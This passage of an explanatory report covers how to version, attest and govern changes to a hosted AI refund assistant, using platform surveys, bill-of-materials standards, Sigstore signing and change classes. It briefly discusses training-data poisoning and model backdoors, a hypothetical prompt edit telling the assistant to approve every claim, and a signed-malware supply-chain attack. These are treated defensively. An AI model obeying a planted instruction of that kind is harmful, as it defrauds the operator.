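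A customer could have gone through all ten releases without editing any files. The digest of the customer's settings file would not have revealed the changes, because the file contained the same text, "deepseek-chat", throughout. DeepSeek published its changes, so a customer who logged the time of every call could later match most calls to a release, but this method depends on the provider keeping a public history. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or other versioned names, and five documented a name that customers could use to stay on one snapshot, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently stood for.

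It is hard to tell from a model's name whether it is a snapshot or an alias. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots since its Claude 4.6 models, but elsewhere in the same paper they give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* calls chat-latest, released on 28 May 2026, a snapshot, although OpenAI had changed the model behind it three times by 7 October. The entries for those changes do not give dated names for the new models. OpenAI recommends models other than chat-latest for production use.

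A snapshot name also stops working eventually. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. It plans to shut down the alias gpt-5 on the same day, so customers using the alias will have to move too. Song treats a forced move like this as a separate release, with the replacement model in a new manifest and a new round of tests. This also seems right when the shop chooses to change models, since the assistant's behaviour can change just as much.

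### What the customer of a hosted model can record

If the shop downloaded a model and ran it on its own machines, it could hash the weights. As the customer of a hosted model, it has no weights to hash. It can still record quite a lot:

- the exact model name it asked for, and whether the provider describes that name as fixed;
- the model name that came back with each response, the time, and the response's own identifier;
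- the company and address that served the request, since several companies may host one model;
- every setting it sent;
- a dated copy of the provider's page explaining the name.

The requested name, the service address and the settings belong in the release manifest, and the details of each response belong in the run manifest. Saving a copy of the provider's page takes little effort and preserves its contents if the provider later edits it. Azarang did this for the platform survey, hashing every page and logging the date, which produced 779 records. If someone repeats the survey and gets a different result, they can tell whether the page has changed or whether they interpret it differently.

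These records still depend on what the provider reports. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let outsiders check whether a response came from the same weights, system prompt and classifiers as its published evaluations. A provider can also fix or break its serving software without renaming the model. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how two GPT-6 models processed images and kept the models' names.

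Abraham and Bucknall report that Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps older versions available under their hashes. Someone who tests a model in March and notes the hash can call the same version in June and expect it to be bit-for-bit identical. None of the other fifteen companies they examined offered an equivalent, though Replicate's system shows that it is technically possible.

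A customer who can't obtain the content and recompute the hash has to trust that Replicate computed it honestly. The hash also probably covers the packaged model but not the prompts, tools and documents a customer adds, since Replicate is one of the platforms where Azarang found no default digest of the whole configuration.

### What 47 platforms record

Azarang read the documentation of 20 continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) platforms, which automatically build, test and release software, and 27 platforms that serve models or run agents. Azarang graded four kinds of record on each platform, giving 188 grades in all. A record counted as default if the platform makes it whenever someone uses the ordinary feature, as opt-in if someone has to switch on or add a separate feature, and as absent if the relevant pages describe no such record.

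| Record | CI/CD platforms (20): default / opt-in / absent | Agent and model platforms (27): default / opt-in / absent |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the code package or model | 5 / 4 / 11 | 7 / 2 / 18 |
| Who approved a deployment, and when | 13 / 2 / 5 | 8 / 5 / 14 |
| Provenance | 0 / 6 / 14 | 11 / 3 / 13 |
| Digest of the whole behavioural configuration | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 2 / 25 |

No platform recorded a digest of the whole configuration by default. This is unsurprising for the CI/CD platforms, which handle packages of code and do not represent prompts or tool manifests. Sixteen agent and model platforms gave the configuration a fixed version number by default, two offered one as an option, and nine had none.

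A few platforms come close to a full digest. Ollama, a program for running models locally, computes a digest of the weights, prompt template, system prompt and model parameters, but leaves out the serving configuration. Hugging Face identifies each state of a stored model by its content, but its hosted service uses whichever state is latest by default.

The named versions also have gaps. Google's Vertex AI keeps unchangeable revisions of an agent, but they contain the addresses of stored files, not the files themselves, and a change to some fields outside the revisions applies to all of them at once. On Vercel, a team-wide routing rule can send requests to a different model without a new deployment. Dify lets users delete old versions. In each case, a customer could have a valid version number and still be unable to tell what had run.

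Approval records were the most widely available of the four because the CI/CD platforms keep them. Google's Cloud Build stores the approver's account, the time, the decision and any comment for every build that needs approval. The agent and model platforms keep weaker records. Several record who requested a deployment but not who approved it, and one overwrites the recorded name whenever someone edits the entry. The most complete deployment log among them is off by default, and users can't recover entries from before it was turned on.

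The pattern reverses for provenance, which no CI/CD platform recorded by default, while 11 of the 27 agent and model platforms did. Three of those 11, Amazon SageMaker, Vertex AI and Azure ML, link items by storage address, so the link still works if someone replaces the file at that address. NVIDIA's catalogue uses digests, but only for models NVIDIA publishes.

The zero for full digests is the survey's main result, and it looks fairly solid. Azarang graded every cell twice, the second time blind to the first grades. The two grades matched in 150 of the 188 cells overall and in 43 of the 47 cells for full digests. In the other four, Azarang had marked the record as default in the first pass but not in the blind one. Azarang settled all four in favour of the stricter reading, reasoning that a digest of part of the configuration does not count. Someone who gave credit for partial coverage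 might find a few exceptions, though Azarang found none in the blind pass.

The approval and provenance figures are less reliable, since the two passes agreed on only 16 and 17 of the 27 agent and model platforms. Azarang also used Claude for both passes, so they may share mistakes that two human readers would not. The survey grades companies' own documentation, so if that documentation overstates what a platform does, the true number with fixed named versions is below 16.

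### OpenAI and Anthropic since the survey

OpenAI's stored prompts were one example of named versions. A developer saved a prompt on OpenAI's servers, then called it by an identifier and a version number. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the feature and advised customers to move the prompt text into their own application code. On 18 November, OpenAI's list of deprecations still gave 30 November as the shutdown date for both stored prompts and Agent Builder, its visual tool for assembling agents. Because that listing predates the scheduled shutdown, it does not confirm that OpenAI went through with it.

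Azarang expected the withdrawal to leave OpenAI with no named versions, but it may be an improvement for customers. Many teams keep their code in Git, which identifies every saved state of a project by a digest of its contents. That digest automatically covers a prompt stored in the code, whereas OpenAI's version number was only a name. But staff can no longer edit the prompt without changing the program, which was the reason Bandara and colleagues gave for keeping the two separate.

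In September 2026, after Azarang's survey, OpenAI launched a new service with saved agents, which hold a model, instructions, tools and other settings. According to OpenAI's *Agents*, each saved agent has a creation time and a last-update time but no version number or digest. Developers can create, retrieve, list, update and delete saved agents, but they cannot list earlier versions. OpenAI explains that each session copies the configuration when it starts, so later edits affect only new sessions. A customer therefore needs to save its own copy before each edit. That copy would still be incomplete, because OpenAI adds the customer's instructions to its own base instructions.

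Anthropic has moved towards named versions. Its *Define your agent* describes agents whose model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills share one version number. The number starts at 1 and goes up each time an update changes something, and an update that changes nothing returns the existing version. Developers give the current number with each update to ensure it starts from a known state. An agent that delegates to others uses the versions of them that were current when someone last saved the delegating agent.

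This covers much of the behavioural configuration, including permissions on tools, but the agent has no field for a retrieval index. An outside MCP server could also change its tools while the agent's version number stayed the same. The version number is a counter, so nobody can recompute it from the content. A customer who wants a digest can retrieve the configuration, remove the identifier, version number and timestamps that Anthropic adds to the response, put the rest into standard form and hash it. If those fields were left in, two identical configurations would have different digests.

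Other companies use similar designs. Microsoft's Foundry service creates a new unchangeable version whenever someone creates or updates a voice agent. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* distinguishes a live version, which developers can edit, from named versions, which can be deleted but not modified. Snowflake recommends turning the live version into a named one before using it in production.

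### Same behaviour with different digests, and the reverse

If someone accidentally types a second space after a full stop in the refund assistant's prompt, the digests of the prompt and the whole manifest both change. The assistant may well behave exactly as before, but the extra space can change the tokens that the model receives, so the assistant could behave differently. The digest doesn't show how large that difference might be, because adding one space changes the digest as much as rewriting the prompt from scratch.

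The shop could avoid the nuisance by collapsing double spaces before both hashing and sending the prompt. If it sends the spaces as typed, the digest should change, and someone has to decide whether the edit needs testing. Treating every new digest as a new release keeps that decision visible. A program that ignored small edits would hide it, even when the edit was an added "not" that reversed an instruction.

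Equal digests do not guarantee equal outputs either. At any temperature above zero, the software picks each token partly at random. Song notes that even at zero, outputs can vary because of rounding and because serving software groups requests into batches whose size depends on how busy the service is. Two customers could send release 18 the same message a minute apart and get differently worded replies, or occasionally different decisions.

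More persistent differences come from parts of the system that the manifest leaves out, and Azarang acknowledges that these can make two systems with identical digests diverge. For the refund assistant, the obvious candidates are the provider's serving software and the system message that the provider adds. The model itself would be another if the shop had used an alias for it. When the assistant starts to behave differently under an unchanged digest, the shop can at least rule out changes to its own prompt, tools and rules, provided that it computed the digest from the files production was using.

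A digest also does not show who made it. An intruder who replaced the prompt could recompute every digest in the manifest, and the entries would still agree with one another. Staff would notice only if they had kept the approved digest somewhere the intruder could not reach, or if the approver had digitally signed it.

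## Provenance: bills of materials and signed attestations

Suppose the manager who approves release 18 signs its digest. An intruder who later changes the prompt can't produce the manager's signature on the new digest. The signature alone doesn't list what is in the release or show when the manager signed it. People often confuse three kinds of record that cover these matters:

- An inventory lists what is in a system, for example that release 18 contains a certain prompt, three tools and a certain model. A bill of materials is an inventory in a format that software can read.
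- An attestation is a signed statement about an item identified by its digest, for example that 19ac5d passed the refund tests.
- A log records what someone stated and when, for example that the shop's test service submitted its statement about 19ac5d at 14:02 on 6 May.

An inventory, a signature and a log can each exist without the others. An anonymous spreadsheet can be a complete inventory, and a log can preserve a false statement unaltered. A signed bill of materials entered in a public log combines all three.

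### What the bills of materials cover

Manufacturers have long kept parts lists called bills of materials. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, customers can check whether they have it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) with 17 partner organisations. The elements include each component's name, version, digest and licence. The guidance also applies to AI software, but it allows an SBOM to omit files that aren't code, so the shop could follow it and still leave out the system prompt.

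Two formats are in wide use, and both now cover AI. One is SPDX, developed by a community within the Linux Foundation. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, added an AI profile and a Dataset profile. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a working group with more than 90 contributors considered 103 possible fields and settled on 36. The group made only a few compulsory, choosing those that real projects were most likely to be able to fill in. The AI profile covers a model's identity, licence, architecture, training, evaluation metrics and known risks. The Dataset profile covers where the data came from, how its suppliers collected and processed it, and whether it contains sensitive information.

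CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has supported a machine-learning bill of materials since version 1.5. The CycloneDX *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, which uses version 1.7, treats a model as a component, much like a software library. It identifies a model on Hugging Face by the repository's name and the digest of its saved state. When a repository holds the same model at several numerical precisions, the guide shows how to identify the exact file.

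In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 minimum elements for AI systems: ten about the document itself, nine about the system as a whole, thirteen about models, ten about datasets, two about infrastructure, four about security and two about performance. The list specifies what information to include rather than a file format. An author who can't access a model's files to hash them, as with the shop's hosted model, should mark the digest as unknown.

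The table shows where the parts of the refund assistant's release would go in these three and in two research proposals, TAIBOM and AgentRiskBOM. A dash means the documentation describes no dedicated place for that part.

| | System prompt | Tool manifest | Guardrail policy | Test results | Approval of a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0 AI and Dataset profiles | – | – | Safety considerations, as description | Evaluation metrics for the model | – |
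| CycloneDX ML-BOM | Prompt templates | Software, agents and protocols used with the model | Safety guardrails, as description | Benchmarks and metrics for the model | – |
| G7 minimum elements | – | Outside services, as part of the data flow | Input and output filters; controls on prompt injection | Security metrics | – |
| TAIBOM | A general configuration record | – | – | Signed record of the tested system | – |
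| AgentRiskBOM | Digests and change control | Descriptions, permissions and risk levels | Rules on which actions need a human | – | – |

General-purpose fields can provide a partial way around these limits. CycloneDX lets an organisation register a name and add its own properties, so the shop could add one containing the digest of its tool manifest. Another company's software could not interpret the property unless the two companies had agreed on its meaning.

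The gaps are widest for the parts that an operator writes. A bill of materials that covered only the model, code and data would be identical for releases 17 and 18. The G7 group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, which would have been relevant here, but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an extra layer for agents that refers to existing bills of materials for the software and the model. The layer records what an agent may do: its tools and permissions, its memory, the reach of its credentials, the actions that need a human's approval and the logs it keeps. It stores digests of prompts instead of their text, because few companies would agree to reveal the text. For release 18, it would show that the amount a tool could pay out had quadrupled. The approvals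 it records are for an agent's actions, such as paying a large refund, rather than for putting a release live.

Dutta and Moharir scored four kinds of bill of materials on 16 capabilities. Their own format, AgentRiskBOM, got 14 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary SBOM, 1.5 for an AI bill of materials and 2 for a machine-learning one. These totals mean little, because they chose the capabilities themselves and designed AgentRiskBOM to record 13 of the 16. The zero scores are more informative. Dutta and Moharir found no dedicated place for tool permissions, credentials or approval rules in any of the three older kinds.

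They also made 33 changes to the descriptions of 13 open-source agents, such as adding a tool or turning off logging. Their comparison program detected and correctly classified all 33. A comparison of two structured files should achieve this, but it depends on someone recording the change. If a developer raised the refund limit and forgot to update the AgentRiskBOM file, the program would not detect the change.

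*TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, addresses the links between entries in a bill of materials. An ordinary bill of materials can name a dataset and a model, but the reader has to take its author's word that the model was trained on that dataset. TAIBOM gives the training data, training code, weights, configuration and running system a signed, versioned record each, and connects the records with digests. A reader can then trace the deployed weights back to the data and code that the producer signed for.

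Safronov and colleagues present this as a way to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. TAIBOM can show that a dataset changed after someone signed it, but if the harmful examples were already there at signing, the digest will match and the check will pass. Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" in their sense doesn't mean secure.

### How widely companies use them

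Evidence that bills of materials are being adopted for AI is mostly anecdotal. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) mention several companies that sell tools for AI bills of materials, at least two open-source projects, and more than one major contractor that claims to keep such bills internally. They still describe practical use as at an early stage. Rajbahadur and colleagues report industrial pilots of the SPDX profiles, including a case study at a multinational company. Azarang found that NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue and supplies a bill of materials for each digest. None of this evidence shows what share of suppliers publish AI bills of materials.

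Legal requirements for bills of materials are stronger for ordinary software than for AI. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The EU's AI Act also requires detailed technical documentation but, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, doesn't specifically require an AI bill of materials.

The largest study in this area, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), measures how much of a bill of materials a program can fill in from what publishers have already made public. It used an OWASP tool to generate 97,940 bills of materials from the public pages of models with more than 100 downloads. The models' publishers didn't write these documents, so the study doesn't measure adoption.

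The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, which overstates how complete the documents were, because a fifth of the points came from required fields, such as the format version and serial number, that the tool always fills in. The part about the model's training, limitations and intended use was only 20% complete on average. About 73% of the documents gave a licence and 39% named a dataset. Almost all had a description, but it was more than placeholder text in only 211 of the 97,940.

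### Making and checking an attestation

Suppose the shop wants a signed record that release 18 passed its tests. Its test service can produce one in five steps:

1. **Digest.** The service hashes the release manifest that it tested and gets 19ac5d.
2. **Statement.** It writes a short file with the digest, the type of claim and the claim itself. In-toto, a widely used framework for such statements, calls these the subject, the predicate type and the predicate. In simplified form, the file might contain `subject: 19ac5d`, `predicate type: test result` and `predicate: 212 passed, 0 failed`.
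3. **Signature.** The service has a pair of keys: a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may see. It computes a signature from the statement and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the statement, and the check fails if a single character has changed.
4. **Identity.** A public key is only a number, so something has to connect it to a person or system. Sigstore, a free signing service, asks the signer to log in through an identity provider. It then issues a certificate that links a new public key to that account or automated process. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, and the signer discards the private key after use, which leaves no long-lived key to steal.
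5. **Public log.** Sigstore enters the signature in a log that anyone can read. The time of the entry shows that the signer used the certificate before it expired. The owner of an identity can also search the log for signatures that they never made.

The log's structure makes it hard for the operator to alter old entries unnoticed. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single digest remains, which depends on every entry. To prove that one entry is in the log, the operator supplies the digest that pairs with it at each level. This takes about log₂(n) digests for a log of n entries, or 30 for a billion. If the operator changed an old entry, the final digest would no longer be consistent with those outsiders saved earlier.

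Before deploying release 18, the shop's release program hashes the manifest and compares the result with the digest in the statement. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. Without the digest comparison, the program could deploy release 19 with release 18's attestation.

Two more checks depend on rules the organization has to write itself. These rules set which signers it accepts for this kind of statement and what the statement has to contain. An attestation from an intern's laptop, or one that reports 40 failed tests, can pass every cryptographic check.

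### What in-toto, SLSA and model signing prove

Three open standards apply this method to different things.

| | What the signer signs | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Statements about steps in making a product | The expected parties reported carrying out the expected steps on these digests | Whether the steps were the right ones |
| SLSA build provenance | A description of how a platform built a file | Which platform built the file, and from which source | Whether the source is safe |
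| OpenSSF model signing | A list of digests, one for each file in a model | The files are the ones that the signer signed | How the signer made the model and how it behaves |

With in-toto, a project's owner can sign a plan, called a layout, that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. A customer can then check the signed records of the steps against the layout. For the refund assistant, the layout might require one signed record from whoever edited the prompt and another from the test service. In-toto would still accept a layout with no testing step because, as Azarang notes from its specification, it is not meant to judge whether a layout is sound.

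SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) concerns the build, the step that turns source code into a finished package. Build Level 1 requires a record of the build. Level 2 requires the build platform to sign that record. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing secrets. These levels suit the shop's application better than its prompt, because the prompt doesn't need to be built.

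The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) created its model-signing standard for models that consist of many large files. If someone replaces a weight file, the signature check fails. The shop can't apply the standard to a hosted model, because the provider keeps the files. Other methods, such as hardware-backed proof, are needed to show what a provider's servers are running.

### Malware with valid attestations

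On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. TanStack is a set of tools for building web applications. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

According to SLSA (2026), the attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow and planted files in a cache that the genuine release process used. They then copied that process's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to sign through Sigstore. *The malware was signed. The signature was real. The package was poison*, published by Patch Day Alert, reports that the certificates correctly linked the packages to TanStack's real workflow, running on the main branch of its repository. Unit 42, a security research team, calls these the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance.

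Anyone who checked the digest, the signature, the signer's identity and the log would have accepted the packages. Several reports said the attestations met Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this because the platform that produced them did not isolate builds as Level 3 requires. The objection is fair, since Level 3 forbids one build from planting cache entries for another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps. But the attestations looked exactly like genuine ones, so a customer has to find out separately how well the platform protects its builds.

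Better isolation also can't stop an authorised developer from releasing harmful code in the normal way. If an employee adds a line telling the refund assistant to accept every claim, and the manager approves it without reading it, the shop's systems will still sign the release correctly. The signature shows where the release came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether it is safe or suitable for handling refunds.

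CISA explains that an author's signature on an SBOM assures the recipient that the SBOM is the one the author created, but that accuracy and completeness need different checks. One option is to scan the software for components that the SBOM doesn't list.

### How many attestations an outsider can check

Azarang studied whether projects that set up attestations actually publish ones that outsiders can find. The study covered 30 public projects that release software through GitHub's automated workflows. It compared the level of assurance that each project's workflow declared with the level that its published records supported, on this scale:

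| Level | What has to happen before a release |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Someone with authority approves it |
| 2 | An automated check passes, but its result isn't tied to a digest |
| 3 | An automated check passes, and its result is tied to the digest of what it checked |
| 4 | As level 3, and the approval refers to the same digest |

Level 2 isn't necessarily safer than level 1, since a human approval and an automated test guard against different problems. The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3, because the evidence identifies a particular file only from level 3 onward.

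Azarang chose 15 projects because they had adopted attestation or SLSA tools, and 15 others because they were popular and released software often. A program saved 1,116 responses from GitHub, and Azarang graded every project twice from that archive, the second time without access to the first grades. The two grades matched for 23 of the 30 projects on the declared level and for 19 on the realised level.

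All 15 adopters declared level 3, as expected from how Azarang selected them. Five reached it, because their release files had digests and anyone could look up the matching attestations. Two reached only level 2, because their files had digests but the lookup found no attestation. Azarang could not determine the level of the other eight, in seven cases because the releases contained only source code. The workflows of those seven projects attest to packages published on other sites, such as package registries, which the study didn't cover.

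Azarang added the rule for these seven after both rounds of grading. An outside check had shown that the projects without digests had uploaded no files. GitHub automatically generates source archives for every release but doesn't compute digests for them. Under the new rule, if a release has no uploaded files, its realised level at 3 or above counts as undetermined, not as a measured lower level. This changed nine grades across the two groups.

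This rule change seems justified, although making it after seeing the results invites suspicion. A file's absence from GitHub doesn't show whether the package on another site has an attestation. The change also didn't affect the five successes, because both rounds of grading had already found the same five. It did keep the seven adopters that an outsider couldn't check from being counted as falling short. Of the seven that an outsider could check, five had done what they declared.

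Seven projects are too few for a reliable success rate. Only a project's administrators can see some of GitHub's settings, so the true levels may be higher. In the comparison group, five projects declared level 1, six declared level 2 and four declared level 3. One published better evidence than its workflow required. No project in either group declared level 4, in which the approval names the exact digest.

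A project at level 3 can still release something harmful, because an attestation signed with a stolen token would pass the same lookup. The study also covers code packages, so even the five successes didn't involve a record of prompts, tools or model versions.

### Whether to make the inventory public

A public bill of materials saves time when something goes wrong. Suppose researchers find a hidden backdoor in a popular open model, and a small supplier has sold the shop a fine-tuned version of it. If the supplier's bill of materials names the original model, the shop can find out within minutes that it has a problem. Otherwise the shop has to ask the supplier, which may have to ask its own supplier. Friedman and Leiserson also argue that buyers who can see what went into a product can favour suppliers that choose their components carefully.

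The most obvious objection is confidentiality. Friedman and Leiserson accept that many of the largest developers treat their training data and models' ancestry as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have authors mark what is missing. CISA asks authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding, so that a customer at least knows what to ask about.

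Publishing an operator's prompts and guardrail rules can also help attackers. A fraudster who knows that the refund assistant pays claims of up to $200 without human review will ask for $199. Publishing a digest instead of the text hides most content, but not content that is easy to guess. If the shop published the digest of the refund limit alone, anyone could hash every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matched. The shop can avoid this by adding a long random value to the limit before hashing and keeping that value secret.

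Inventories also go out of date. CISA wants a new SBOM for every release, but concedes that cloud software can change so often that this would overwhelm both supplier and customer. Redwerk's *AIBOM Fields Explained* counts 27 of the 50 G7 elements that software can generate and 23 that people have to write, such as the intended use and the sensitivity of a dataset. Redwerk sells related services, and another reader might divide the list differently, but it rightly points out that nobody notices when the handwritten entries become wrong, because nothing breaks. Even an accurate list can miss tools that an agent connects to only at runtime.

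The inventory may go unchecked. A customer who downloads a model can hash the weights and compare the result with the published digest, but to test a claim about the training data, they would need the data and enough computing power to retrain the model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that an inventory does little for security until organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

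Such tools need entries they can compare. Friedman and Leiserson criticise some elements of the G7 list, such as "security controls", as too open-ended for comparison. They count 48 elements in the list instead of 50. Two suppliers could both follow the list and produce documents that no program could usefully compare.

Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a requirement that suppliers keep track of what is in their products and answer customers' questions about it, without having to hand over the full list. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of software components on similar terms. Customers would have to trust the supplier's answers, although contract law and outside certification could discourage false ones. They therefore see this as a step towards shared bills of materials, once industry and government have agreed on what these must contain.

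The refund shop could keep the full manifest of release 18 private, give its bank a short list of the main components, and add a signed statement containing the manifest's digest to a public log. If a customer later disputed a refund, the shop could show the manifest to an investigator, who could recompute the digest and confirm that the shop had committed to that manifest before the dispute began.

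## Change: which changes need testing, approval or disclosure

A change is any difference between two release manifests. A corrected comma and a new payment tool both show up as differences in the digests, so the shop still has to decide which changes need a day of testing and a manager's attention.

The manifest doesn't record test suites, graders or approval rules, so staff could loosen any of them without altering a digest. A practitioners' guide, agent-axiom's *Change Management for Agent Systems* (2026), counts edits to test data, grading logic and approval rules as changes in their own right. This is sensible, because a lenient grader can let a bad release through. The manifest also doesn't record a provider's changes to the software behind a hosted model.

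### By item, by behaviour or by authority

A team can judge a change by which item it modifies, how much it changes measured behaviour, or what new authority it gives the system. Authority means what the system can do without a person's agreement: which tools it can call, how much money it can pay out, what data it can read and where it can send that data.

Rules based on which item changed are the quickest to apply. The guide from agent-axiom includes a short, deliberately simple program that rates a change as high-risk if it touches the ability to write data or send it outside, medium-risk if it touches a prompt or policy, and low-risk otherwise. The program has no field for the model, so it rates a model swap as low-risk, although the guide's own list rates changes in model routing as medium-risk. It also rates a spelling correction in the prompt the same as a complete rewrite.

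To judge a change by its effect on behaviour, a team runs the same tests before and after the change and compares the results. This can reveal effects nobody predicted, but only in situations the tests cover.

Authority is harder to measure than it looks. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a risk score for agents in banks:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's freedom from human review, from 1 to 5. T is the sum of points for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool gets between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. A score below 15.2 puts the agent in the lowest of three risk tiers.

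The refund assistant gets 0.5 points for looking up orders, 2.5 for passing cases to a human and 5 for paying refunds, so T is 8. It sends exceptions to staff and handles ordinary refunds alone, so A is 4. If the shop sets I at 4, the score is 12.8. Raising the refund limit to $200 changes neither T nor A, because the assistant has the same three tools and the same kind of oversight. The score changes only if someone also raises I. Setting I at 5 brings the score to 15.2 and moves the assistant into the middle tier, so the tier depends on whether a person chooses 4 or 5 for I.

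The ceiling on T also hides some changes. An agent with four irreversible tools already has the full 20 points, so adding a fifth doesn't raise T. Narayanan and Nagaraj had a good reason for the ceiling, since their score is meant to rank agents and, without it, a search agent with 60 read-only tools would rank alongside one that executes trades. But a team can judge a change better by comparing the old and new permissions directly.

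The table applies each way of judging to five changes the shop might make.

| Change | Item | Likely movement in behaviour | New authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "recieve" in the instructions | System prompt | Probably none that tests could detect | None |
| Add "If in doubt, approve the refund" | System prompt | Possibly large | None |
| Switch models because the provider is retiring the old one | Model | Unknown before testing | None |
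| Add a page that extends the returns period from 30 to 60 days | Retrieval documents | Large for late returns, none elsewhere | None |
| Raise the refund limit from $50 to $200 | Tool manifest, system prompt | Small on most test suites | Four times as much money per refund |

The spelling correction and the new instruction each change one line of the same file and no permissions, so only testing can tell them apart. The instruction gives the assistant no new power, but may lead it to use its existing power more often. If the assistant approves 50 more doubtful claims a day at an average of $40, the shop loses up to $2,000 a day, even though the limit hasn't changed.

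Tests can just as easily miss the higher limit. If only one of the shop's 212 tests involves a refund between $50 and $200, the new limit changes that one result and moves the overall pass rate by less than half a percentage point. A rule that ignored movements below one point would let the change through. The change to the returns page would not move the pass rate at all if the suite had no questions about late returns. A rule based on which item changed would catch the page only if it distinguished policy documents from, say, advice on cleaning lamps.

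The model swap gives the agent no new authority and might not change the scores, but all the earlier results came from a different model. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its provider changed the model and reinstate it only after new tests, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. That is a cautious response to an unannounced change. When a provider gives months of notice before retiring a model, the shop can test the replacement in advance and avoid an interruption.

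Since each way of judging misses something, a change should count as material if any of these conditions holds:

- It gives the system new authority.
- It moves measured behaviour by more than a margin that the team set before testing.
- It alters the model, instructions, tools, guardrail policy or policy documents, and tests have not yet shown that the effect stays within the margin.

Under the last condition, the spelling correction counts as material until it passes a test run. This takes little effort when the tests are automatic.

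The team should compare each release with the last baseline it tested in full. Suppose the margin is three percentage points and each of five edits raises the approval rate by one point. If the shop compares each release only with the one before, no edit exceeds the margin, but the approval rate ends up five points above the level the manager accepted.

### Four classes of change

If a team treats every material change the same way, it will either rush the dangerous ones or waste time on the rest. The agent-axiom guide therefore sorts changes into low, medium and high risk. The scheme below broadly follows that guide and adds a class for emergencies, because a faulty refund assistant, for example, can keep paying out money overnight.

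| Class | Examples | Tests | Reviewers | Rollout | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Spelling correction; new page on lamp care | Automatic suite | One colleague | Everyone at once | Automatic entry with both manifest digests |
| Standard | One-line prompt edit; new returns policy | Automatic suite, plus new cases for this change | The item's owner and one other person | A small share of conversations first | Short change request |
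| High-risk | Higher refund limit; new payment tool; new model | As for standard, plus attempts at abuse | The service's owner and a fraud or security specialist | In stages, with conditions for stopping | Full change request |
| Emergency | Switching off refunds; returning to an earlier approved release | Quick check that the fix works | One person on call | Everyone at once | Immediate entry, full review within days |

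A release takes the class of its most serious change, so nobody can slip a new payment tool through alongside some spelling corrections.

The guide lets low-risk changes go out without prior tests. This seems unwise for prompts, because rewording alone sharply changed one model's behaviour in *Read and Ignore*, and an automatic test suite takes little of anyone's time.

The extra tests should suit the change. For a new policy, agent-axiom recommends testing cases the system should allow and cases it should refuse. For a tool, the checks include whether repeating a call repeats its effect, which would make the refund assistant pay a customer twice. For a new model, a team should compare quality, speed, safety and cost.

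The emergency class needs a strict limit, or people will use urgency to avoid review. Staff should be able to use it only to remove authority or to restore an already approved release. The limit is harder to apply when a provider withdraws a model without warning and the shop has no approved replacement. The shop could switch to an untested model with the refund tool turned off, so that the assistant answers questions and passes every claim to a human. An emergency change should also expire after a few days unless someone puts it through the normal process.

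### The change request for release 18

Release 18 is a high-risk change because it will let the assistant pay larger sums without a person's approval. The change request combines the fields that IEEE's 1998 standard required, such as the need for the change and its urgency, with those that agent-axiom recommends, such as the risk class, the tests, how to undo the change and the most damage it could do.

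| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested by, date, urgency | Head of customer service, 28 April, normal |
| Releases | From 17 (7be4f2) to 18 (19ac5d) |
| Tool manifest | 51c7ae to e06b42: refund limit rises from $50 to $200 |
| System prompt | 8f2b61 to 3d9e07: the line stating the limit now says $200 |
| Affected but not edited | Guardrail policy (a9d310), which enforces the limit |
| Reason | Last quarter, staff approved 940 of 1,000 claims between $50 and $200, after an average wait of two days |
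| Class | High-risk: more money per refund without human review |
| Tests | Full suite; refunds of $50, $51, $200 and $201; a $400 claim split in two; the same refund call sent twice; false damage claims; conversations that began under release 17 |
| Greatest loss | $5,000 a day, when the payment account stops automatic refunds |
| Reviewers | Head of customer service; fraud specialist |
| Rollout | 5% of conversations for a week, then all |
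| Return to release 17 if | The assistant pays any refund above $200, or fraud losses exceed $500 in a week |

The test results and the approval come later, in records of their own.

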